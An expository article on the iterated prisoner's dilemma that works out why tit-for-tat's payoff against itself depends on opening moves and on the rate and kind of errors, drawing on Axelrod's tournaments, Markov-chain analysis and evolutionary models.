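# Tit-for-tat against itself: why its payoff depends on opening moves and rare errors, and how evolutionary models assign it a value

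## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the payoff of one rule against another

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners' sentences that gave it its name. Game theorists, biologists and political scientists have since used it to model cooperation, mostly in its repeated form, in which the same two players play many rounds and can respond to earlier moves.

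A player of the repeated game needs a rule for choosing moves. The best-known rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. A rule's payoff depends on the rule it meets, which may be itself. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if both open with cooperation and neither makes an error, but otherwise they can get stuck in a worse pattern of play. Working out what tit-for-tat earns against itself therefore takes some care, and models of evolving populations require that payoff.

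### The payoffs

A single round has four possible payoffs. The table shows the row player's payoff for each outcome, using the values found in most of the literature.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Work on the repeated game adds the condition 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating throughout. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, players who take turns average 2.5 a round, while those who cooperate average 3.

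Biologists often prefer a version with fewer parameters, the donation game. Cooperating lowers the actor's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, with b greater than c, so R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Both conditions then hold automatically. Defecting instead of cooperating raises a player's payoff by c whatever the other player does, so R + P = T + S. This equality fails for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Some results about averages are therefore simpler in the donation game than in general.

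### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Two simpler rules serve as comparisons. AllC always cooperates, and AllD always defects. Tit-for-tat falls between them and became famous through the work of the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported a tournament between computer programs that he had solicited mainly from experts in game theory. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a program that moved at random, and against a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, scored highest, with an average of 504 points per match.

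*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints and re-analyses the full score table, in which tit-for-tat earns exactly 600 points against its copy, or 3 a round. The table also shows that tit-for-tat took first place without winning a single match, since it can never outscore its co-player.

Axelrod then ran a second tournament with 63 entries, whose designers knew the results of the first, and tit-for-tat won again, partly by luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run on modern machines and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen came first in most of the others. In the original code, the function for tit-for-tat only returns the co-player's previous move. It cooperates on the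 first move because the tournament code starts every match as if both players had just cooperated.

### Two ways of scoring a long game

If both players know which round is the last, each has reason to defect in it, since no retaliation can follow. That settles the last round, so the same reasoning applies to the one before, and so on back to the start. To block this argument, theorists usually leave the length open and fix only a continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows. The expected length is then 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Axelrod announced a stopping chance of 0.00346 after each move of his second tournament, which makes δ equal to 0.99654 and gives a median length of 200 rounds and a mean of about 289. (In practice he drew five lengths in advance and gave every pair the same five, with an average of 151.)

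The *discounted payoff* weights each round by the chance of reaching it. If a player earns π₀ in the first round, π₁ in the next and so on, it is

(1 − δ)(π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …).

The factor 1 − δ turns an expected total into an amount per round, so a player who earns 3 every round scores 3. One can also read δ as reflecting a preference for early payoffs over late ones in a game that never ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry points out that the choice between these readings makes little mathematical difference.

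The *long-run average payoff* applies to a game that never ends and has no discounting. Totals can't be used to compare rules in such a game, because every stream of positive payoffs adds up to infinity. The long-run average is instead the limit of the mean payoff over the first n rounds as n grows. For arbitrary rules, that mean may not converge. It does for any pair of deterministic rules with finite memory, because their moves eventually repeat in a cycle, and the long-run average is then the average over that cycle.

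Tit-for-tat against AllD shows how the discounted payoff differs from the long-run average. Tit-for-tat loses the first round and defects from then on, earning 0, 1, 1, 1, ..., while AllD earns 5, 1, 1, 1, .... The discounted payoffs are δ for tit-for-tat and 5 − 4δ for AllD, or 0.9 and 1.4 when δ is 0.9. The long-run average is 1 for both, because one round's advantage vanishes in an infinite average. For many purposes it is convenient to ignore how the game began, but this is safe only where the beginning has no lasting effect.

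### Writing a rule as four numbers

Rules for the repeated game can use the whole history of play, but much of the theory covers only *memory-one rules*, which depend only on the previous round. Such a rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round, in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move written first. AllC is (1, 1, 1, 1) and AllD is (0, 0, 0, 0). Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), because it cooperates after CC and DC, the two outcomes in which the co-player cooperated.

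Tit-for-tat ignores its own last move, so it belongs to a smaller family called the *reactive rules*. Two probabilities define a reactive rule: p, the probability of cooperating after the co-player's C, and q, the probability of cooperating after the co-player's D. In the longer notation a reactive rule is (p, q, p, q), and tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0.

Neither notation specifies the first move, when there is no previous outcome to respond to. A suspicious variant of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection and then copies therefore has the same four numbers as the original. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) includes the opening move by adding a number at the front, so that tit-for-tat becomes (1, 1, 0) as a reactive rule and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) as a memory-one rule. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek,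 Jeong and colleagues, 2016) leaves it out. The usual justification for leaving it out is that the first move stops mattering in a sufficiently long game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, this requires that none of the rule's probabilities be exactly 0 or 1, but all of tit-for-tat's are.

### Markov chains, with two states

When two memory-one rules play each other, the probability of each outcome in a round depends only on the outcome of the previous round. This makes the game a *Markov chain*, a set of states (here the four outcomes) with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to each other one. Each of these probabilities is the product of the two players' probabilities of making the required moves, with the second player seeing the previous outcome in reverse. After CD, for instance, the probability that both cooperate next is the first player's probability of cooperating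 after CD times the second player's probability of cooperating after DC.

Let the second player be AllC. Only two outcomes can then occur, CC and DC. Suppose the first player cooperates with probability 0.9 after CC and 0.3 after DC. If the game opens with CC, the chance of finding the players there in later rounds runs 0.9, 0.84, 0.804 and so on downwards; if it opens with DC, the chance of CC runs 0.3, 0.48, 0.588 and so on upwards. Both sequences approach 0.75. To find that figure directly, look for a share x of CC that one more round leaves unchanged:

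x = 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x), which gives x = 0.75.

The shares 0.75 and 0.25 are the *stationary distribution* of the chain, and they determine the long-run payoffs regardless of the opening move. The first player gets 3 in three quarters of the rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 3.5, and AllC averages 2.25.

Replacing 0.9 and 0.3 with 1 and 0 makes the first player always repeat its own last move. The equation becomes x = x, which every share satisfies, so there is no longer a single stationary distribution that determines the payoff. With the same four numbers, a player who opened with C earns 3 every round and one who opened with D earns 5. Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 make this problem possible but don't always cause it. AllD against AllD, for example, reaches DD whatever happens first.

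### Two kinds of error

Axelrod's tournaments had no errors, in the sense of moves that depart from a player's rule. Some entries did use chance. In the surviving code, Danny Champion's entry draws a random number to determine whether it retaliates, so the Stanford Encyclopedia is wrong to describe the field as wholly deterministic. But these random moves were not errors, because the designers had built them into the rules.

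An *implementation error* occurs when a player makes the opposite of the intended move. Baek and colleagues give each player a small probability ε of doing so in any round, so an intended probability p of cooperating becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Tit-for-tat then becomes (1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε, ε), or (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01) when ε = 0.01. No probability is now zero or one, so every outcome can follow every other and the chain has exactly one stationary distribution.

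In a *perception error*, one player makes the move it intended but the other misreads it. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor modelled this by adding random noise to the payoffs from which players had to infer each other's moves. When a tit-for-tat player misreads a C as a D, it defects in the next round, and an onlooker could not distinguish this from an accidental defection. The type of error matters more for rules that also consult their own last move, because the players agree about what happened in the round after an accidental move but not after a misreading.

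Even a low error rate changes the tournament results. When Knight and colleagues reran the original entries with a 1% chance of flipping each move, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. They point out that many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned noise.

### Why a population model needs every pair

A tournament ranks a fixed list of entries. An evolutionary model lets the mixture change: the players in a population meet one another, and rules that score well become more common, through reproduction or imitation. In the most widely used version, the *replicator dynamics*, a rule's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its own average score and divided by the average score of the population. To compute those averages, the modeller needs one number for every pair of rules, the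 payoff of the first against the second. With AllC, AllD and tit-for-tat (TFT), discounted payoffs and δ = 0.9, the matrix looks like this:

| Payoff to the row rule | against AllC | against AllD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AllD | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| TFT | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

In a population split evenly between AllD and tit-for-tat, AllD averages 1.2 and tit-for-tat 1.95, so tit-for-tat grows from 50% to about 62% in one generation. Tit-for-tat scores slightly less against AllD than AllD does, and makes up for this only when it plays itself. The share of the population it needs to spread depends on its payoff against itself, the bottom right-hand entry. With a 3 there, tit-for-tat spreads once it makes up about 6% of the population. With a 2 and the other entries unchanged, it would need about 14%.

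A rule's payoff against itself, its entry on the diagonal, matters more as the rule becomes common. Baek and colleagues study the extreme case, in which new rules appear so rarely that nearly everyone uses the same one at any given time. The average payoff and the level of cooperation then come entirely from rules playing against themselves. In Axelrod's first tournament, each submitted rule played itself in one of its fifteen matches, and when Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament without such matches, tit-for-tat still won. But once tit-for-tat has taken over a population, it plays only against itself, so everyone earns its diagonal payoff.

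## Three patterns that two error-free tit-for-tat players never leave

Two tit-for-tat players who never err each copy the other's previous move, so each outcome is the previous one with its two letters swapped. Swapping leaves CC and DD unchanged, so they repeat, while CD and DC alternate.

The game is a Markov chain with the transition matrix below. Each row represents the outcome of one round, and its entries are the probabilities of each outcome in the next round.

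| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after CC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after CD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| after DC | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| after DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After CD, for example, the first player cooperates with probability 0 and the second with probability 1, so DC follows with probability (1 − 0) × 1 = 1. Every row contains a single 1, so only the opening moves can be random.

### What each pattern pays

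A *closed class* is a set of outcomes that play never leaves once it has entered. This matrix has three closed classes that contain no smaller closed class.

| Closed class | Opening moves that lead to it | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| CC | both cooperate | R = 3 |
| CD and DC, in turn | one cooperates, the other defects | (S + T)/2 = 2.5 |
| DD | both defect | P = 1 |

In the alternating class, each player exploits the other in one round and suffers the retaliation in the next. The usual condition 2R > T + S guarantees that this is worse than mutual cooperation, but the definition of a prisoner's dilemma doesn't guarantee that it is better than mutual defection. If S were −4 instead of 0, alternation would average 0.5, less than the 1 from mutual defection. Most of the literature rules this out by also assuming T + S > 2P, as Chen and Zinger (2014) point out in *The Robustness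 of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. The donation game always satisfies this assumption, and alternation in it gives each player an average of (b − c)/2 per round, half the payoff from mutual cooperation.

### Why the four numbers fix no payoff

Solving for the stationary distribution, which settles the long-run payoff for most pairs of memory-one rules, gives too many answers here. Let the shares of CC, CD, DC and DD be v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄. One more round swaps the middle two and leaves the others alone, so the shares stay the same whenever v₂ = v₃. Every distribution of the form

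(u, v, v, w), with u + 2v + w = 1,

is therefore stationary. The corresponding payoff is 3u + 5v + w, which can be any number from 1 to 3. The distribution (½, 0, 0, ½) gives 2, for instance, and (0, ½, ½, 0) gives 2.5.

Akin (2013), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a general test for whether the chain has a single stationary distribution. It does exactly when subtracting 1 from each diagonal entry of the matrix leaves a matrix of rank 3, meaning that three of its four rows are independent. For two tit-for-tat players, the first and last rows become all zeros and the third is the negative of the second, so the rank is only 1. The rank is two short of 3 because the chain has two extra closed classes.

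The equality v₂ = v₃ means that both players earn the same long-run payoff, though it does not determine how large that payoff is. Akin proves that the payoffs are equal when tit-for-tat plays any co-player, and following a game shows why. Once the co-player has exploited it, tit-for-tat defects until the co-player cooperates, and the outcome of that round is DC. It then cooperates until the co-player next defects, which gives CD. The two kinds of unequal round therefore alternate, however many equal rounds come between them, so their totals never differ by more than one.

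### The payoff for given opening moves

Suppose the first player opens with C with probability y, and the second does so independently with probability y′. The game then enters the cooperative class with probability yy′, the defecting class with probability (1 − y)(1 − y′), and the alternating class otherwise. Each player's expected long-run average is

3yy′ + 2.5[y(1 − y′) + (1 − y)y′] + (1 − y)(1 − y′) = 1 + 1.5(y + y′) − yy′.

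This average is 3 if both players are certain to cooperate at the start, 2.89 if both do so with probability 0.9, and 2.25 if both toss a coin. The 2.25 is an average across pairs, since a quarter of the pairs that toss coins earn 3 each, half earn 2.5, and a quarter earn 1. In the donation game, R + P = T + S, so the product term vanishes and the average is (b − c)(y + y′)/2.

The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* show how unusual it is for the opening to matter forever. A player with a reactive rule cooperates with probability q + (p − q)x if the co-player cooperated with probability x in the previous round. Any difference in the opening probabilities is therefore multiplied by p − q each round as it passes back and forth between the players. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the factor is 0.6, and less than 1% of the difference remains after ten rounds. Tit-for-tat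 has p = 1 and q = 0, so the factor is 1 and the difference never shrinks. The notes also give the long-run share of cooperation when a reactive rule plays itself as q/(1 − p + q), which is undefined for tit-for-tat because it becomes 0/0.

If the game has a continuation probability δ below 1, the alternating players no longer earn the same average payoff. The one who opened with C earns 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which gives a discounted average of 5δ/(1 + δ) per round, while the other averages 5/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9 these are about 2.37 and 2.63, and both approach 2.5 as δ approaches 1. Each player still averages 3 under mutual cooperation and 1 under mutual defection, whatever δ is.

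### Running averages and limits

The alternating class has a second difficulty, separate from the choice between classes. After an opening of CD, the probability of finding the players at CD runs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so the first player's expected payoff in round n has no limit as n grows. The running average does converge, to 2.5. Its first six values are 0, 2.5, 1.67, 2.5, 2 and 2.5. It equals 2.5 after every even round and is 2.5/n lower after every odd round n, so after 101 rounds it is 2.475.

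Akin uses the alternation of two tit-for-tat players to illustrate why the long-run payoff has to be a limit of averages. He notes that for any two memory-one rules and any opening, the running average of the outcome probabilities converges to a stationary distribution.

Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, get the long-run shares by averaging the powers of the transition matrix M. For two tit-for-tat players the calculation is short. Two swaps restore the original order, so M² is the identity matrix I, and the powers alternate between M and I forever. Their average approaches (M + I)/2:

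| Opening outcome | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| DC | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row gives the long-run shares for one opening outcome. The four rows are not all the same, so the stationary distribution is not unique. Averaging over rounds smooths out the alternation, but the averages still depend on which class the players start in.

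When opening moves are random, the outcome probabilities can stay constant even though some pairs alternate. For example, if both players open with C with probability 0.7, the chances of CC, CD, DC and DD are 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09 in every round, yet 42% of pairs alternate between CD and DC. The probabilities change from round to round only when the players' probabilities of opening with C, y and y′, differ.

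### Other pairs with the same problem

The *grim* rule, (1, 0, 0, 0), cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated. When it plays itself, CC repeats and every other outcome leads to DD, so there are two closed classes, with payoffs of 3 and 1. Unlike tit-for-tat, it has no alternating class, but its payoff still depends on the opening. The average payoff is 1 + 2yy′, because the players defect permanently unless both cooperate in the first round.

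Opening moves also have a lasting effect on tit-for-tat's payoff against some quite different rules. One is win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), the rule (1, 0, 0, 1), which repeats its last move after earning T or R and changes it after P or S. In the pairs below, tit-for-tat's move comes first. If both players open with C, they cooperate forever. If they open with CD, tit-for-tat retaliates and WSLS, having just earned 5, defects again, which gives DD. WSLS then switches to cooperation while tit-for-tat copies its last defection, which gives DC. Next, tit-for-tat cooperates and WSLS, having just earned 0, switches back to defection, which returns them to CD. Over each three-step cycle, each player earns 0, 1 and 5 once, an average of 2 per round, compared with 3 if both had opened with C.

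Akin names the two properties that most often cause this. A rule is *agreeable* if it always cooperates after CC, and *firm* if it always defects after DD. If both players' rules are agreeable, CC is a closed class, and if both are firm, so is DD. Tit-for-tat and grim are both agreeable and firm, so any pairing of them has at least these two classes. The alternating class arises when both players always defect after CD and always cooperate after DC. Two players with the rule (1, 0, 1, 0.5), who cooperate after DD half the time, will eventually leave DD, but once they start alternating they never stop.

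The alternating class is also more fragile than the other two. Akin considers players who copy the co-player's last move with probability a and repeat their own with probability 1 − a. With a = 0.9, the rule is (1, 0.1, 0.9, 0). If two such players open with CD, they go to DC with probability 0.81, stay at CD with probability 0.01, and move to CC or DD with probability 0.09 each. They eventually settle into CC or DD with equal probability, so their expected long-run payoff is 2. The same holds for any a strictly between 0 and 1, however close to 1. At a = 1, the rule is tit-for-tat, and the payoff from this opening is 2.5.

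How common are such pairs? In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson published a formula that gives the long-run payoffs of two memory-one rules as a ratio of two determinants. It fails when the denominator is zero, which happens exactly when there is more than one stationary distribution. Chen and Zinger list the cases in which this happens for tit-for-tat and a class of related rules. For tit-for-tat, their list comes down to three conditions on the co-player's rule, any one of which is enough:

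- It always cooperates after CC and never after CD.
- It always cooperates after DC and never after DD.
- It always cooperates after CC and never after DD.

Eight of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules, including tit-for-tat, grim and WSLS, meet at least one of these conditions. Each condition restricts only two of the co-player's four probabilities, so tit-for-tat also has the problem against many partly random rules.

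Mirani and McAvoy state, however, that the vast majority of pairs of memory-one rules have a unique stationary distribution, and that only certain combinations of zeros and ones allow several. They add that the distribution is unique if one rule has all four probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, unless the other is (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its own last move. So if even one of two tit-for-tat players makes implementation errors, their payoff doesn't depend on the opening.

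### In what sense the payoff is not well defined

Tit-for-tat has no well-defined payoff against itself if "tit-for-tat" means only the four numbers (1, 0, 1, 0), neither player errs, and the game never ends. This claim depends on all three assumptions, but in different ways.

Whether tit-for-tat has a single payoff against itself depends mainly on how the rule is defined. Akin separates a *plan*, which prescribes every move after the first, from a *strategy*, which is a plan together with an opening move. In his terms, the tit-for-tat plan has no single payoff against itself, while the tit-for-tat strategy earns exactly 3 in every round. The rule that won Axelrod's tournaments opened with cooperation, and *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* still defines it that way. The claim that tit-for-tat has no single payoff against itself is therefore false for the rule as usually defined.

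The endless game matters here because theorists expect the opening to be irrelevant in it. When the continuation probability is below 1, the first round always carries some weight, so the four numbers alone determine the payoff of hardly any rule, and tit-for-tat isn't special. For endless games, *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) treats the first move as negligible. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* leaves it out for all reactive rules, on the grounds that long-run behaviour does not depend on it. This is true almost everywhere in the square of rules that paper studies, but not at the corner occupied by tit-for-tat.

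Tit-for-tat earns P = 1 against itself only if both players open with D, so a general formula for the payoff of *extortionate* rules can mislead when applied to it. These rules hold a co-player's gains above P to a fixed fraction of their own, and they never cooperate after DD. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) gives their payoff against themselves as P "in general" and counts tit-for-tat as a trivial member of the family, which would seem to give tit-for-tat a payoff of 1. The formula works for ordinary extortionate rules because they sometimes defect after CC, so two of them eventually fall into DD and stay there, but tit-for-tat never defects after CC.

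The three patterns persist only if neither player errs. In *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) describe two deterministic players as trapped in a loop set by their first moves. If the players make implementation errors at a fixed rate ε, however small, they escape any such loop after on the order of 1/ε rounds, so T, R, P and S are enough to determine their payoff. It is the average of the four, 2.25, even if both players opened with cooperation.

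## How rare errors change the payoff, and why the kind of error matters

Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes stay in whichever pattern their opening moves set up. A single mistake moves them into another pattern, and they stay there until the next mistake because the rule has no way to return them to the first. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, describe this as a weakness that Axelrod's error-free tournaments did not reveal.

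### From one pattern to the next

Suppose both players make implementation errors at the same rate ε, independently of each other and of earlier rounds. The table shows a pair that starts by cooperating and makes two errors.

| Round | Intended moves | Mistake | Actual moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | none | CC |
| 2 | CC | first player defects | DC |
| 3 | CD | none | CD |
| 4 | DC | none | DC |
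| 5 | CD | second player cooperates | CC |
| 6 | CC | none | CC |

After the mistake in round 2, the second player retaliates in round 3 while the first copies the second's earlier cooperation, and the two begin to take turns defecting. This ends in round 5, when the second player is due to defect again but cooperates by accident. If the first player had instead defected by accident in round 5, both players would have defected from then on.

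Mutual defection also lasts until someone makes a mistake. When one player cooperates by accident, the other copies that move in the next round, and the pair alternates again. A single mistake therefore takes the players from CC or DD into alternation, never directly from one to the other.

| Change of pattern | Mistake that causes it | Chance per round |
|---|---|---|
| CC to alternation | either player defects | 2ε |
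| Alternation to CC | the player due to defect cooperates | ε |
| Alternation to DD | the player due to cooperate defects | ε |
| DD to alternation | either player cooperates | 2ε |

These chances are approximate, since they leave out rounds in which both players err. Such rounds have probability ε², or one in 10,000 when ε is 0.01.

### The share of time in each pattern

Without errors, any shares of the form (u, v, v, w) for CC, CD, DC and DD are stationary. With errors, the players must also enter each pattern as often as they leave it over a long game. They leave CC at a rate of 2ε × u. Alternation takes up a share 2v of the rounds, and they move from it to CC at a rate of ε × 2v. Setting these rates equal gives u = v. The same comparison for DD gives w = v, so each of the four outcomes has a share of 1/4, and the pair spends half its time in alternation.

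The long-run average payoff to each player is therefore

(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

The shares are exact, although the rates were approximate. The probability that the next round is CC is (1 − ε)² after CC, ε(1 − ε) after CD, ε(1 − ε) after DC, and ε² after DD. These four probabilities add up to 1, and so do the corresponding four for every other outcome. So if each outcome has a share of 1/4 in one round, each also has a share of 1/4 in the next.

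This argument does not require ε to be small. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) gives the general condition that, for two memory-one rules, the long-run shares are unique at any error rate above 0 and up to 0.5. At 0.5, the intended move has no influence on the actual one, so the players are in effect tossing coins. Their long-run average payoff is the same as that of two tit-for-tat players who err once in a million rounds.

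The shares remain 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 even if only one player makes mistakes, though each pattern then lasts twice as long. The player who errs earns as much as the other, because CD and DC are still equally common.

### Why rarer errors do not bring the payoff back to 3

The error rate doesn't affect the share of rounds the players spend in each pattern, because it scales the rates of entering and leaving equally. It affects only how long each visit lasts, which is about 1/(2ε) rounds. With ε = 0.01, the players stay in a pattern for about 50 rounds at a time, and with ε = 0.0001 for about 5,000. Rarer errors prolong mutual cooperation, alternation and mutual defection by the same factor. The payoff is therefore 2.25 whenever both players have the same error rate above zero, but it is 3 if neither makes errors and both open with cooperation.

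Under most other familiar rules, errors have less effect on the average payoff as they become rarer. When one of two AllC players defects by accident, both go back to cooperating in the next round without needing another mistake. To a first approximation, Imhof and colleagues give two AllC players an average of R − ε(2R − S − T), which is 2.99 when ε is 0.01. For two AllD players they give P + ε(S + T − 2P), or 1.03. Both values approach the error-free payoff as ε approaches zero. Their value for two tit-for-tat players, (T + R + P + S)/4, doesn't depend on ε.

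The difference depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave a pattern and how many to return. For tit-for-tat, one mistake is enough to do either. For the grim rule, which cooperates only after CC, one mistake ends mutual cooperation, but restoring it takes two mistakes in the same round. This is so much rarer that the share of CC is only about ε/2, and the payoff of grim against itself falls to P = 1 as errors become rare.

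*The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games* (El Seidy, Arafat and Taha, 2013) calculates such limits for every pair of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules. It writes the long-run shares as a fixed part plus a correction proportional to ε, and solves for both together. When a pair has several error-free stationary distributions, as two tit-for-tat players do, the limit is the only one for which the correction equation has a solution. For tit-for-tat against itself, the limit is 1/4 for each outcome and the correction is zero. Three other rules also have equal shares against themselves in the limit, and like tit-for-tat, each copies or reverses one player's last move.

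Tit-for-tat against win-stay, lose-shift has the same limit. Without errors, the pair either cooperates forever and earns 3, or repeats a three-round cycle that averages 2. With rare equal errors, it cooperates a quarter of the time and is in the cycle for the other three quarters, so the average is 2.25.

Teravainen reaches the same diagnosis in *Optimal Behavior of Contrite Tit-for-Tat Under Infinitesimal Rate of Error*, using methods that the economist Peyton Young developed to find which states remain likely as the error rate approaches zero. In most systems, some states become negligible as errors become rarer, but when tit-for-tat plays itself, the probability of the states that produce defection does not shrink to zero.

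### Molander's result and a simulation

Molander's *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) showed that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. The "generosity" in the title refers to the remedy, which is to forgive some defections. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players lose a quarter of what they would otherwise earn. In the donation game they lose half, because the average of R, S, T and P is half the reward for mutual cooperation.

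Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat. Verifying an article from the 1980s*, checked the result by simulation, using a Python package for repeated prisoner's dilemma matches. Tit-for-tat played 500-turn matches at various noise levels, both against itself and against a player that cooperates at random half the time. The average scores in the two sets of matches agreed, as Molander's analysis predicts.

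Tit-for-tat against a random player is a fair benchmark, even though only the opponent is random by design. Tit-for-tat repeats the opponent's coin tosses one round late, and each toss is independent of the last, so the four outcomes are equally common and both players average 2.25 per round. Match length also matters in such a test. With noise of 0.1, the cooperative opening adds less than 0.01 to the average payoff per round over 500 rounds, but with much rarer noise it would add a good deal more.

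### When one kind of mistake is commoner

So far we have assumed that mistaken defection and mistaken cooperation are equally likely, but we have no general reason to expect this. Let a be the probability that an intended C turns into D, and b the probability that an intended D turns into C. Here b is an error rate, not the benefit in the donation game. Tit-for-tat then becomes the reactive rule with p = 1 − a and q = b.

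The payoff is easiest to find by following individual moves. The first player's move in round 4 copies the second player's move in round 3, which copied the first player's in round 2, which copied the second player's in round 1. Likewise, the second player's move in round 4 traces back to the first player's opening move. The game therefore consists of two chains of copied moves that never affect each other.

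| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain from the first player's opening | first player | second player | first player | second player |
| Chain from the second player's opening | second player | first player | second player | first player |

Without errors, each chain consists entirely of C or entirely of D, and the alternating pattern is the case with one chain of each.

With errors, a chain changes from C to D with probability a in each round, and from D to C with probability b. Its long-run share of C, written s, must stay the same from one round to the next:

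s = (1 − a)s + b(1 − s), which gives s = b/(a + b).

Each player's moves come from the two chains in turn, so each player cooperates a share s of the time. In any one round the two players' moves belong to different chains. In the long run they are therefore independent, so CC has a share of s², CD and DC have s(1 − s) each, and DD has (1 − s)². The average payoff is

Rs² + (S + T)s(1 − s) + P(1 − s)²,

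which equals 1 + 3s − s² with the usual numbers.

| Error rates | Share of cooperation, s | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0: only mistaken defections | 0 | 1 |
| a = 3b | 1/4 | 1.69 |
| a = b | 1/2 | 2.25 |
| b = 3a | 3/4 | 2.69 |
| a = 0: only mistaken cooperation | 1 | 3 |

The two kinds of mistake affect the payoff by changing how much time the players spend in each pattern. Mistaken defections end mutual cooperation (CC) at a rate of about 2a, and mistaken cooperation ends mutual defection (DD) at a rate of about 2b. If b = 3a, a visit to CC lasts three times as long on average as a visit to DD. Alternation also leads to CC three times as often as to DD. The players therefore spend 9/16 of their time in mutual cooperation, 6/16 in alternation and 1/16 in mutual defection.

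The two chains are independent only if the players' mistakes are. In the extreme case where the players err only in the same round, with equal rates, each joint mistake moves a pair from CC to DD or back, but an alternating pair keeps alternating forever. The payoff would then depend on the opening again, at 2 for pairs that open with CC or DD and 2.5 for the rest.

If two error-free players each open with C with probability s, their expected payoff is 1 + 3s − s², the same formula as for independent mistakes. Without errors, this is an average across pairs, each of which stays in one pattern. With errors, every pair goes through all three patterns, and the formula gives an average over time within a single game. The ratio of the two error rates then determines the payoff, as the opening probabilities do when there are no errors.

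In the donation game the formula reduces to s times R, so players who cooperate in a share s of their moves earn that same share of the cooperative payoff. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, give the general reason. The donation game is *additive*, meaning that a player's payoff is the sum of two amounts that each depend on only one player's move. Total payoffs therefore depend on how often each player makes each move, not on which moves coincide. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it does matter which moves coincide, so the formula keeps a term in s².

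### A limit that depends on the direction

The share s depends only on the ratio of a to b, so shrinking both rates in proportion doesn't change the payoff. A pair with a = 0.03 and b = 0.01 earns 1.69, and so does a pair with a = 0.00003 and b = 0.00001. As both rates approach zero, the payoff can therefore approach any value from P to R, depending on their ratio. For example, it approaches 2, halfway between P and R, if mistaken defections are about 1.6 times as common as mistaken cooperation.

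If p and q are plotted as the axes of a square, tit-for-tat is the corner where p = 1 and q = 0. Along each straight line into that corner from inside the square, the ratio of a to b is fixed and so is the payoff. Equal errors correspond to only one of these lines. At most points of the square, a small change in p and q changes the payoff only a little, but near this corner an arbitrarily small change can move the payoff from almost 1 to almost 3.

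The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* take the two extreme limits. The payoff is P if q goes to 0 first and then p goes to 1, and R if the order is reversed. The notes call the payoff non-analytic at tit-for-tat, meaning that no power series in p and q can describe it around that point.

The payoff can approach either extreme even when both kinds of mistake are possible. If b equals a², for instance, mistaken cooperation becomes negligible relative to mistaken defection as a shrinks. The payoff is 1.03 when a = 0.01 and b = 0.0001, and it approaches 1 as a approaches zero. Swapping the two rates gives 2.99.

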